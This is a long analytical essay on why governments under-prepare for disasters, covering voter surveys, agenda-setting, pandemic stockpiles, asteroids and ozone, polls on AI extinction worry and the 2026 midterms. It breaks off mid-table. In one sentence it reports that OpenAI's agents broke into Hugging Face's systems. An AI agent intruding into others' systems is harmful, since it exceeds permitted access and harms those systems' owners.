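Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that political scientists have wrongly concluded that voters don't support disaster prevention because they don't reward politicians for it. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and asked whether the government should put prevention or relief first. Sixty-nine percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when people were less worried about Covid, gave similar results.

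They also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had either raised disaster spending, by increasing taxes and cutting other programs, or refused to. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. The researchers told people in the survey what the governor had spent, while a voter in 2000 was unlikely to know that preparedness spending was $1.59 per person over three years. That makes the survey closer to a measure of concern and election returns closer to a measure of salience. If voters would reward prevention but don't hear about it, the second step of the argument, invisibility, matters most.

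Gilens and colleagues offer one check on whether people mean what they say in such surveys. They found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve spending on preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all such referendums. The sample is small, though, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. The comparison makes it hard to claim that voters oppose prevention, but it provides little evidence about whether they re-elect politicians who fund it.

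If voters do support prevention, politicians may not realize it. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Legislators who believe this would have little reason to publicize prevention work, so voters would hear even less about it.

### When voters can't tell prevention from waste

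Voters might also have a good reason to distrust a politician who spends heavily on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. Fully rational voters in the model are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, but they still re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

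A simplified example, not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose that one governor in five is corrupt and always proposes a huge levee, because a friend owns the construction company. Honest governors propose one only when the danger is high, which happens 10 percent of the time. Voters can't judge the danger themselves. The share of levee proposals that come from corrupt governors is then

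0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

A voter who sees a levee proposal should therefore conclude that the governor is probably corrupt. Honest governors know this, so some of them don't propose levees even when the danger is high, which makes the remaining proposals look even more suspect.

The model doesn't establish that real voters reason this way, and Gilens and colleagues have some evidence that they don't. The people they surveyed rated the risk of corruption a weaker reason for preferring relief than several others. But Short, who co-authored the survey, says that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Voters in the model can't see whether the spending is wasteful, so an independent audit, or support from a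 party that would gain from exposing waste, would help in both accounts.

Rewarding disaster relief can also be reasonable. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2023) shows that a disaster no politician caused can still affect how rational voters vote, because it gives them a chance to learn something new about the incumbent. Voters can learn much more about the incumbent from a fast, competent response than from a quiet year with a well-maintained levee.

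### How long gratitude lasts

A politician who prepares for a distant danger needs voters to remember the preparation for a long time. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) measured how long voters remember disaster relief, which is much easier to notice. In August 2002, about a month before a federal election, the river Elbe caused the worst flood in modern German history. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government sent about 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund, and many victims received money before they voted.

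Bechtel and Hainmueller compared the change in the vote for Schröder's Social Democrats in 29 flood-affected districts with the change in the rest of the country. The party's vote had changed by similar amounts in both groups between 1994 and 1998, so a gap that opened after the flood was probably due to the government's response.

| Election | Extra Social Democratic vote in flooded districts |
|---|---|
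| 2002 | 7 points |
| 2005 | 2 points |
| 2009 | About 1 point, and possibly zero |

Some gratitude lasted three years, longer than many theories of voting would predict. But Bechtel and Hainmueller treat these figures as an upper limit, because the aid was huge, easy to credit to the government and perfectly timed. If direct payments after a historic flood win almost no votes seven years later, a safeguard that takes ten years to build can't depend on the gratitude of voters who barely noticed it being built.

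### How a danger gets onto the agenda

Governments sometimes pay for disaster prevention, often in bursts. Political scientists attribute these bursts to how attention works inside institutions as well as among voters.

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner point out that a legislature receives far more warnings than it can handle. It can deal seriously with only a few issues at a time, so it leaves most policies roughly as they are. When pressure on a neglected issue becomes too great, the legislature turns to it and often changes a lot at once. US federal budgets follow this pattern. Most categories change only slightly in most years, but very large changes are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A danger can therefore grow for years without any response, even if every legislator agrees that it deserves one.

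John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three conditions for policy change. People must see a condition as a problem, someone must have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood or the people in office must favor action. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, so advocates who only start drafting a proposal then are often too late.

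A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda, which can give governments a chance to act. In January 2005, California's Department of Water Resources warned of serious flood risks in the Central Valley, which experts called a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The flood didn't change the danger in the Central Valley, but it showed people what a failed levee could do. In November 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved Proposition 1E, which provided $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won 67 percent of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the money.

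Most disasters don't lead governments to prepare more. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage got more relief but not significantly more preparedness spending. It may take a disaster as shocking as Katrina to create an opportunity for policy change, while ordinary floods may lead only to relief payments.

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs described what usually happens after a shock. In his "issue-attention cycle", only experts care about a problem at first. Then an event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it. Next they realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay, and their interest declines. In the last stage, the problem gets occasional attention, and any agencies created during the period of enthusiasm continue to operate.

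Public concern about flooding seems to have faded quickly in New Orleans after Katrina. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters called flood protection the top concern. These figures overstate the decline, because the first question let people name two priorities and some repairs had taken place in between. The levee project that the federal government began after Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965 is a less ambiguous case. The government planned to finish it in 1978, then moved the date to 1991 and later to 2008, and the levees were still unfinished when Katrina arrived.

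Some people who work on new technologies expect the same pattern. Nathan and Hyams's *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021) draws on 16 interviews with officials and others involved in governing AI and biotechnology. Several interviewees thought that better systems would come only after a disaster of some size. Extinction can't serve as that disaster, because nobody would be left to respond. Relying on focusing events to prevent extinction therefore means relying on a smaller disaster of the same kind to happen first, early enough to leave time to put the safeguard in place.

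### California's pandemic stockpile

California went through the whole cycle with pandemics in 14 years, as the Center for Investigative Reporting and the *Los Angeles Times* reported in March 2020.

In 2006 a strain of avian flu was killing more than half of the people known to have caught it, mostly in Asia, though it didn't spread easily between humans. California Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger and the legislature put more than $200 million into preparing for a pandemic. The state bought three mobile hospitals, each with 200 beds, that crews could set up within days. It also bought 2,400 portable ventilators, 50 million N95 respirators (masks that filter out fine particles) and equipment for 21,000 extra hospital beds.

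The 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than officials had feared, and the recession had cut California's revenue. When Jerry Brown became governor in 2011, he faced a deficit of about $26 billion, and the state stopped paying to store and maintain the stockpile and the mobile hospitals, which had never been used. That saved at most $5.8 million a year, in a budget of $129 billion. The state gave local hospitals and agencies ventilators but no money to maintain them.

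Voters did not punish Brown for the decision, and he won re-election easily in 2014. When Covid-19 arrived, his successor, Gavin Newsom, was governor, and in March 2020 he was looking for 10,000 ventilators. The state still had about 21 million respirators, but many had expired. In April, California agreed to buy nearly $1 billion worth of masks from the Chinese manufacturer BYD, at $3.30 for each N95.

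At $3.30 each, replacing the original 50 million respirators would have cost $165 million, or 28 years of the savings. Flu pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which suggests roughly a 4 percent chance each year. At that rate, even if nothing else in the stockpile was useful, keeping the respirators was worth $6.6 million a year, slightly more than the state saved.

This calculation slightly overstates the stockpile's value, because respirators expire after about five years and replacing them would have cost extra. It also leaves out any lives saved, which would probably matter more than the money. The number of lives is hard to estimate. California had enough ventilators by early April 2020 to lend 500 to other states, so the ones missing from the stockpile probably made little difference that spring. In the far worse surge the next winter, hospitals ran short of nurses as well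 as beds. Losing the respirators did more obvious harm, because health workers needed them immediately and governments around the world were trying to buy them.

The case fits the electoral argument closely. One governor paid for the safeguard, a second got the savings, and a third would have received the benefit. The case also shows a weakness in Downs's account of the last stage, since the program created at the height of public alarm didn't last. In September 2020, with attention high again, Newsom signed a law requiring the state to build a new stockpile of protective equipment.

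### Asteroids and the ozone layer

Elected governments sometimes act on remote dangers. The United States has searched for dangerous asteroids, although no asteroid impact has killed large numbers of people in recorded history. In 1994, astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. A congressional committee told NASA to plan a search, and in 1998 the agency set a goal of finding, within ten years, 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least one kilometer across. An asteroid that size could cause a global catastrophe. For much of that time, NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search. It announced in 2011 that astronomers had found 93 percent of these asteroids, and none of those found was on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

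The next asteroid survey went less well. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 meters across by 2020. Asteroids this small are far more numerous and harder to see than larger ones, so the job needed much more money, and by the deadline astronomers had found only about 40 percent. NASA's budget for the work roughly doubled, to about $40 million a year, after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people.

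The response to ozone depletion is stronger evidence that governments can prepare for disasters, because it imposed costs on whole industries. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, years before anyone had observed serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. Every country has since joined, and scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover by about 2040.

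The ozone hole may have mattered less as a focusing event than people remember. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators set it aside in the 1987 talks because nobody had yet proved its cause. Costs and benefits probably mattered more. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By those estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them.

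Both successes involved a limited task at a modest cost compared with the harm, but so did the California stockpile.

| | California stockpile | Large-asteroid survey | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | At most $5.8 million a year to keep | About $4 million a year | $21 billion to the US (1988 estimate) |
| Visible trigger | Avian flu | Comet hitting Jupiter | Ozone hole, perhaps |
| Progress people can measure before a disaster | Very little | Share of asteroids found | CFC production and ozone levels |
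| Can the work be finished? | No | Yes | Mostly, once production ends |
| What it takes to stop | Cutting a budget line | Cutting a budget line | Leaving a treaty and losing trade in CFCs |

Low cost and a visible trigger are therefore not enough to sustain preparation. The stockpile had no progress to report and no finishing point, so each governor had to decide again to pay for it. Unlike an asteroid catalog, ventilators also stop being useful if no one funds their maintenance. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered, or whether California would have kept its stockpile without the recession.

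### Reasoning from famous failures

California's stockpile and the New Orleans levees are famous because the disasters they were meant to protect against happened. Looking only at cases like these can make governments seem much more negligent than they are.

Suppose experts warn of 100 dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of striking in the next decade, and governments prepare well for 80 of them. About ten will strike, and governments will have prepared well for about eight of those. These eight will do limited damage and soon be forgotten, while the other two will become famous. A historian who studies only the famous disasters will find that governments failed to prepare well for any of them, although they prepared well for 80 of the 100 dangers.

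Preparations for dangers that never arrive can also look like mistakes. In 1976 the US government feared a repeat of the 1918 flu and vaccinated more than 40 million people against a new strain. The pandemic didn't come, the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralyzing illness in several hundred people, and many Americans remember the program as a fiasco. The decision may still have been reasonable given what officials knew at the start. Healy and Malhotra suggest that governments can also overspend on prevention, and mention airline security after the September 11 attacks as a possible example.

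Studying only successes can bias the lessons drawn from them. Arguments about long-term policy cite asteroids and ozone because governments acted on both, so what the two have in common may only describe the kind of danger that is easy to deal with.

Healy and Malhotra's study largely avoids both problems because it covers nearly every American county over five elections, whether or not anything memorable happened there. It is therefore better evidence about electoral incentives than stories about levees. But it covers familiar disasters. In 95 percent of its observations, the county had suffered at least one damaging event in the previous three years. Researchers have only a handful of cases of unprecedented dangers, and they could never have a record of failures to prevent extinction.

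## Surveys of how much voters and experts worry about AI

Although researchers have no past human extinctions to study, pollsters can ask people how likely they think extinction is and how much the issue matters to their vote. For AI, the two answers seem almost unrelated.

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction (a measure of concern), but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues (a measure of salience). A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

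That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. About 5 percent of the other voters named AI. Rounding makes these figures imprecise (the 7 percent could be anything from 4 to 11), but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority. Many of the voters who named AI were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs.

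### Why concern and salience come apart

Some voters who tell pollsters that extinction is likely may not fully believe it, since the answer has no consequences for them and is one way to express dislike of AI companies. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the probability of extinction from any cause within a century, the median answer was 5 percent. A quarter of the public could still put it above half, but the low median is a reason not to treat the 27 percent as a careful forecast. Checking whether these voters save less for retirement would be a better test of what they believe.

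Voters may also feel helpless. Someone who thinks nobody can prevent a disaster has no reason to vote on it. Most Americans in Coleman and colleagues' study did think society could reduce the risk of extinction, but they may see no candidate who offers to do it.

Voters may instead have more urgent needs. The Argument let each voter name only two issues, so someone who is behind on rent and caring for a sick parent might name those concerns and leave out AI. If every voter had ranked AI third, the poll would have recorded no one naming it. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The Argument reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. That fits his view, but two industries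 are limited evidence, and voters may have other reasons to protect factory workers.

Finally, the wording of a question can widen the gap. A week after The Argument's poll, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that commissions polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these, 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, while only 7 percent disagreed. But the statement combines two claims, and people tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content.

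The institute also asked voters to choose between two policies, each presented with an argument against it. Sixty-five percent preferred required government review of the most capable models, and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. This is a better question than the earlier ones, and the majority was still large, though smaller. Most American voters are probably concerned about advanced AI, even if no single percentage is reliable. Voters didn't have to give up anything else they wanted from Congress in any of these questions, so their answers don't contradict the 6 percent.

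### What people said when they rejected the 2023 statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed it. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and the roughly 31 percent who disagreed gave several kinds of reasons.

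| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI will bring benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement concerned how AI risk ranks against other dangers, not whether it exists. Some of these people may have wanted governments to work on AI risk and objected only to putting it level with nuclear war. The statement's wording made that objection likely, although many people brought up climate change, which it didn't mention. People younger than the median age gave ranking as their reason more often than older people did (43 percent versus 28 percent). The researchers hadn't planned to compare age groups, so this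 result needs to be replicated.

People who answered "not yet" often thought that settled the matter. It does only if safeguards can be built quickly. If a safeguard takes ten years to build and the danger is eight years away, a government that waits for the danger to appear will be too late. Respondents may have assumed that AI would improve slowly or that governments could respond quickly, but the study included no questions about these assumptions.

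These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because people gave them when AI systems were much weaker. Rethink Priorities also warned that people may not know why they hold a view and may make up a reason when asked.

### The one thing that most worries AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which AI researchers hardly mentioned extinction. The team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analyzed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into categories.

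Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk got 3.4 percent. The team describes this as a corrective to AI safety research's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

But the share of people who name a danger as their top worry doesn't measure how likely they think it is. Suppose every researcher thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI will fill elections with misinformation and a 5 percent chance that it will kill everyone. They might all name misinformation because they expect to see it. The survey would then record zero for existential risk, even though they all see a 5 percent chance of extinction. Conversely, a researcher who puts extinction at 1 in 1,000 may name it because the loss would be so large.

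Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, an organization that studies the future of AI, did ask for probabilities in an earlier survey. In 2023, they asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this approach treats researchers as if they could see the future, and hides how uncertain they are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

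The objection is fair, since expertise in building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects. It is a reason to distrust the 5 percent estimate, but the open question still doesn't measure probability. Both results could be accurate, because many researchers may see a real chance of catastrophe but worry more about something else. By Price's risk management rule, they should still take a 5 percent chance of extinction very seriously.

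The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted worries about alignment and control separately (4.0 percent), along with advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding all five gives 12 percent, slightly more than the largest single category. That total is too high, because some answers fell into more than one category and not everyone who worries about alignment is thinking of extinction. The misuse categories, combined the same way, account for nearly a quarter of answers. Researchers who named losing control of AI as their main worry were therefore a minority however the answers are grouped, but probably more than 3.4 percent.

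About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a human across most tasks, is inevitable. Only around 5 percent of this group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who thought AGI was not inevitable.

The survey is limited evidence of what researchers think in 2026. The team collected the answers in June and July 2024, nearly two years before publishing them, so the answers can't reflect how AI has developed since. The stated response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the team analyzed responses from only about 4 percent of the people it invited. Those who responded may have been more worried or more relaxed about AI than those who didn't.

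O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks that are already of clear concern instead of speculating about future ones. A list of researchers' top worries can't establish that normative claim, because a new scandal can change what researchers worry about without making extinction any less important.

### National security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security, including retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors from the National Security Council. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarizes the results. Most participants expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half said that the risk of humans losing control of AI, potentially causing a catastrophe, was at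 or above the level they considered acceptable.

That is very different from the 3 percent of AI researchers, but IST asked a different question. Participants compared one danger with the most risk they would accept, without having to choose between dangers. "At or above" includes people who thought the risk was exactly at their limit, and so barely tolerable. Someone whose limit is one in a million could call the risk too high while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. The result shows concern about catastrophic risk, which is broader than extinction, but doesn't estimate how likely either one is.

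Only 10 percent of participants called AI-enabled content analysis for automating threats a critical risk, the lowest share for any danger on the list, though Ritika Verma of IST said people can already see it happening. Practitioners judging how serious a danger is may well give more weight to its possible size than to whether it is already happening.

Seventy percent of the security practitioners also said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said this was more agreement than she usually finds among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The security practitioners may know more about the people who want such weapons, or they may be more confident because they are further from the technical work. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research predicting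 that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step away.

IST's participants were not a random sample of national security officials, and 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy. The survey ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding security flaws in software, and the announcement may have raised participants' concern. The survey closed before participants could react to the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

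### AI and data centers in the 2026 midterms

AI suddenly appeared to be a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. In exit polls, 56 percent of respondents rated "AI and data centers" as crucial or a major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute this result to NBC, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a similar one from its own exit polls. The networks may have shared a survey. The firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, including the Associated Press, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), but that may have been a separate poll.

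The figure rose from 6 percent in June to 56 percent in November mostly because the questions were different. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that NBC had also polled voters in October and got a much lower figure.

| Poll | What voters had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Their two top issues | 6% named AI |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centers |
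| Exit poll, November | Whether an issue was a crucial, major, minor or no factor | 56% called AI and data centers crucial or major |

In the exit poll, voters could call as many issues crucial or major as they liked. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reproduces the results for five issues from a post by the journalist Tim Alberta, who gave the sample as 79,668:

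- government corruption: 90 percent
- cost of living: 89 percent
- the Iran war: 74 percent
- immigration enforcement: 73 percent
- AI and data centers: 56 percent

These figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. AI and data centers came last. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent called them "crucial". That figure is probably a better guide to how many people had the subject in mind when they voted.

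AI ranks low among people's concerns in other polls too. Respondents to a survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC ranked the economy and living costs far above it, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In a Marquette poll in Wisconsin, respondents strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

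Data centers probably did become more salient, though. Reason points out that almost nobody would have named them in 2024, so even 3 percent is an increase. In September 2025, a poll by the news site Heatmap found the public evenly split on data centers, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In the November 2026 exit poll, 76 percent opposed having one built in their community. Voters also approved nearly all the local ballot measures to restrict data centers, and votes are better evidence than poll answers.

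It is much harder to say what this means for AI safety. News reports don't even agree on the wording of the exit poll item. Alberta's post has "AI & data centers", CBS News and Reason write "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin write only "data centers". If the item said "AI and data centers", someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about extinction could have given the same answer, and the results can't distinguish them. If it didn't, voters were answering a question about data centers. Neither version measures how many people voted on the risk of losing control of AI.

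According to Reason, voters' main worry about data centers is higher electricity prices. That would make data centers a near danger in all four senses, with victims who can show the harm on their bills. Concern about AI's effects on the environment has also grown over the past year, according to a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, covered in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers also represent voters' fear that AI will take their jobs.

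The AI Policy Institute's June survey offers some support for Steinhauser's view. When voters had to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative included rules for the AI systems inside, 38 percent did. The rules covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining. None of them would lower electricity bills, so the 19-point drop suggests that some of the opposition to data centers is about AI. The survey can't show whether extreme risks or job losses mattered more, because voters saw all the rules together. Some voters may also just have liked the sound of an option with safeguards.

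Politicians can act on these motives without separating them. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on both data centers and the safety of frontier models. William Lawrence, a newly elected representative from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development. His voters may have agreed with him about both, but they could have elected him only because he opposed the data centers. If so, their support for a pause could disappear once someone dealt with their electricity bills.

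## Tests of whether extinction warnings distract from present AI harms

The distraction hypothesis is that extinction warnings reduce attention to AI's present harms. Many critics of the warnings hold this view because they expect remote dangers to compete with near ones. In Michigan, however, William Lawrence's opposition to data centers may have won votes for a pause in AI development, which suggests that concern about a near problem can sometimes help efforts to address a remote one.

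### The case for the hypothesis

*Nature* published its editorial in June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial besides distraction: that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which benefits tech firms, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation.

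Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI systems. In October 2023 she argued that calling hypothetical existential harms more important shifts money and legislators' attention away from existing harms.

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch made a longer case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The group says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In the version it criticizes, people multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, so even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm confined to the present. Loi and colleagues also point to money and access. The foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research, and a fellowship it funded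 placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

At its strongest, the argument has three premises:

1. The public, legislators and funders have limited attention and money.
2. Warnings about extinction take some of it.
3. At least part of what they take would otherwise have gone to present harms.

If all three premises are true, present harms get less attention than they would have without the warnings. Few people would deny the first two, so the dispute is mostly about the third. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors, supports it by arguing that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. But the warnings could also draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or reach people who had never thought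 about AI and who then read about its other harms.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a year, 90 on present harms and 10 on extinction. The next year, after a prominent warning about extinction, it publishes 140 on present harms and 60 on extinction. The share on present harms falls from 90 to 70 percent, but readers get 50 more articles on them. Whether the warning was a distraction depends on how many articles on present harms the paper would have published without it. If the release of a popular chatbot would have raised the number to 160 anyway, the warning reduced coverage of present harms by 20 articles, even though that coverage grew from the year before.

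Two related claims don't assume that attention is limited. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that present harms look trifling beside doomsday. If so, people would judge those harms less serious however much they read about them. If companies use extinction talk to win weak regulation, *Nature*'s complaint about executives could also be true even if public attention to present harms stays the same.

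Some legislators believe that extinction warnings distract from present AI harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it didn't rule out catastrophe.

### Worry and attention during Covid-19

Psychologists were studying a more general version of the question long before ChatGPT. In 2006 Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", according to the Climate Institute's *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*. If she is right, concern about one danger should fall when concern about another rises. The idea gained attention after the 2008 financial crisis, when concern about climate change seemed to decline.

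The pandemic provided a better test, because a frightening new danger appeared suddenly and almost everywhere. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Ratings of how serious climate change was dropped slightly and the other measures didn't change, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *What happens to climate concern in a global pandemic* (2021). Participants even rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19. The survey had no comparison group that escaped the pandemic, so some other event could have kept concern about the climate high. Still, if people had a small, fixed pool of worry, the pandemic should have visibly reduced their concern about climate change.

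Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested worry and attention separately in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. In an early poster on the research, Sisco (2020) reported that attention to terrorism also fell and that worry about one threat tended to spread to others.

Other researchers disagree. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) analyzed climate posts on Twitter from 2019 to 2021. When Covid cases and deaths rose, the posts became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh interpret this as support for a finite pool of worry. But people can stay worried about the climate and post about it less anxiously, or not at all, so tweets may measure attention more than worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*,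 a review of research on young people, calls the evidence on the finite pool mixed and cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

The most plausible reading is that people's attention is more limited than their capacity for worry. If so, opinion surveys are weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis, since legislators can worry about a harm and never take up a bill on it. The pandemic studies are only indirect evidence about AI, though. They concern a near danger that might crowd out a remote one, while *Nature* warned of the reverse. Covid-19 and climate change are also separate subjects with separate experts and agencies, whereas extinction and algorithmic bias both involve AI, so interest in one may spread more easily to the other.

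### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterward.

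They randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. They took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

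Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three scales:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Hoes and Gilardi asked only the capability question in the first experiment. They came to think it mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in the second experiment and used all three scales in the third.

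The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

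| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
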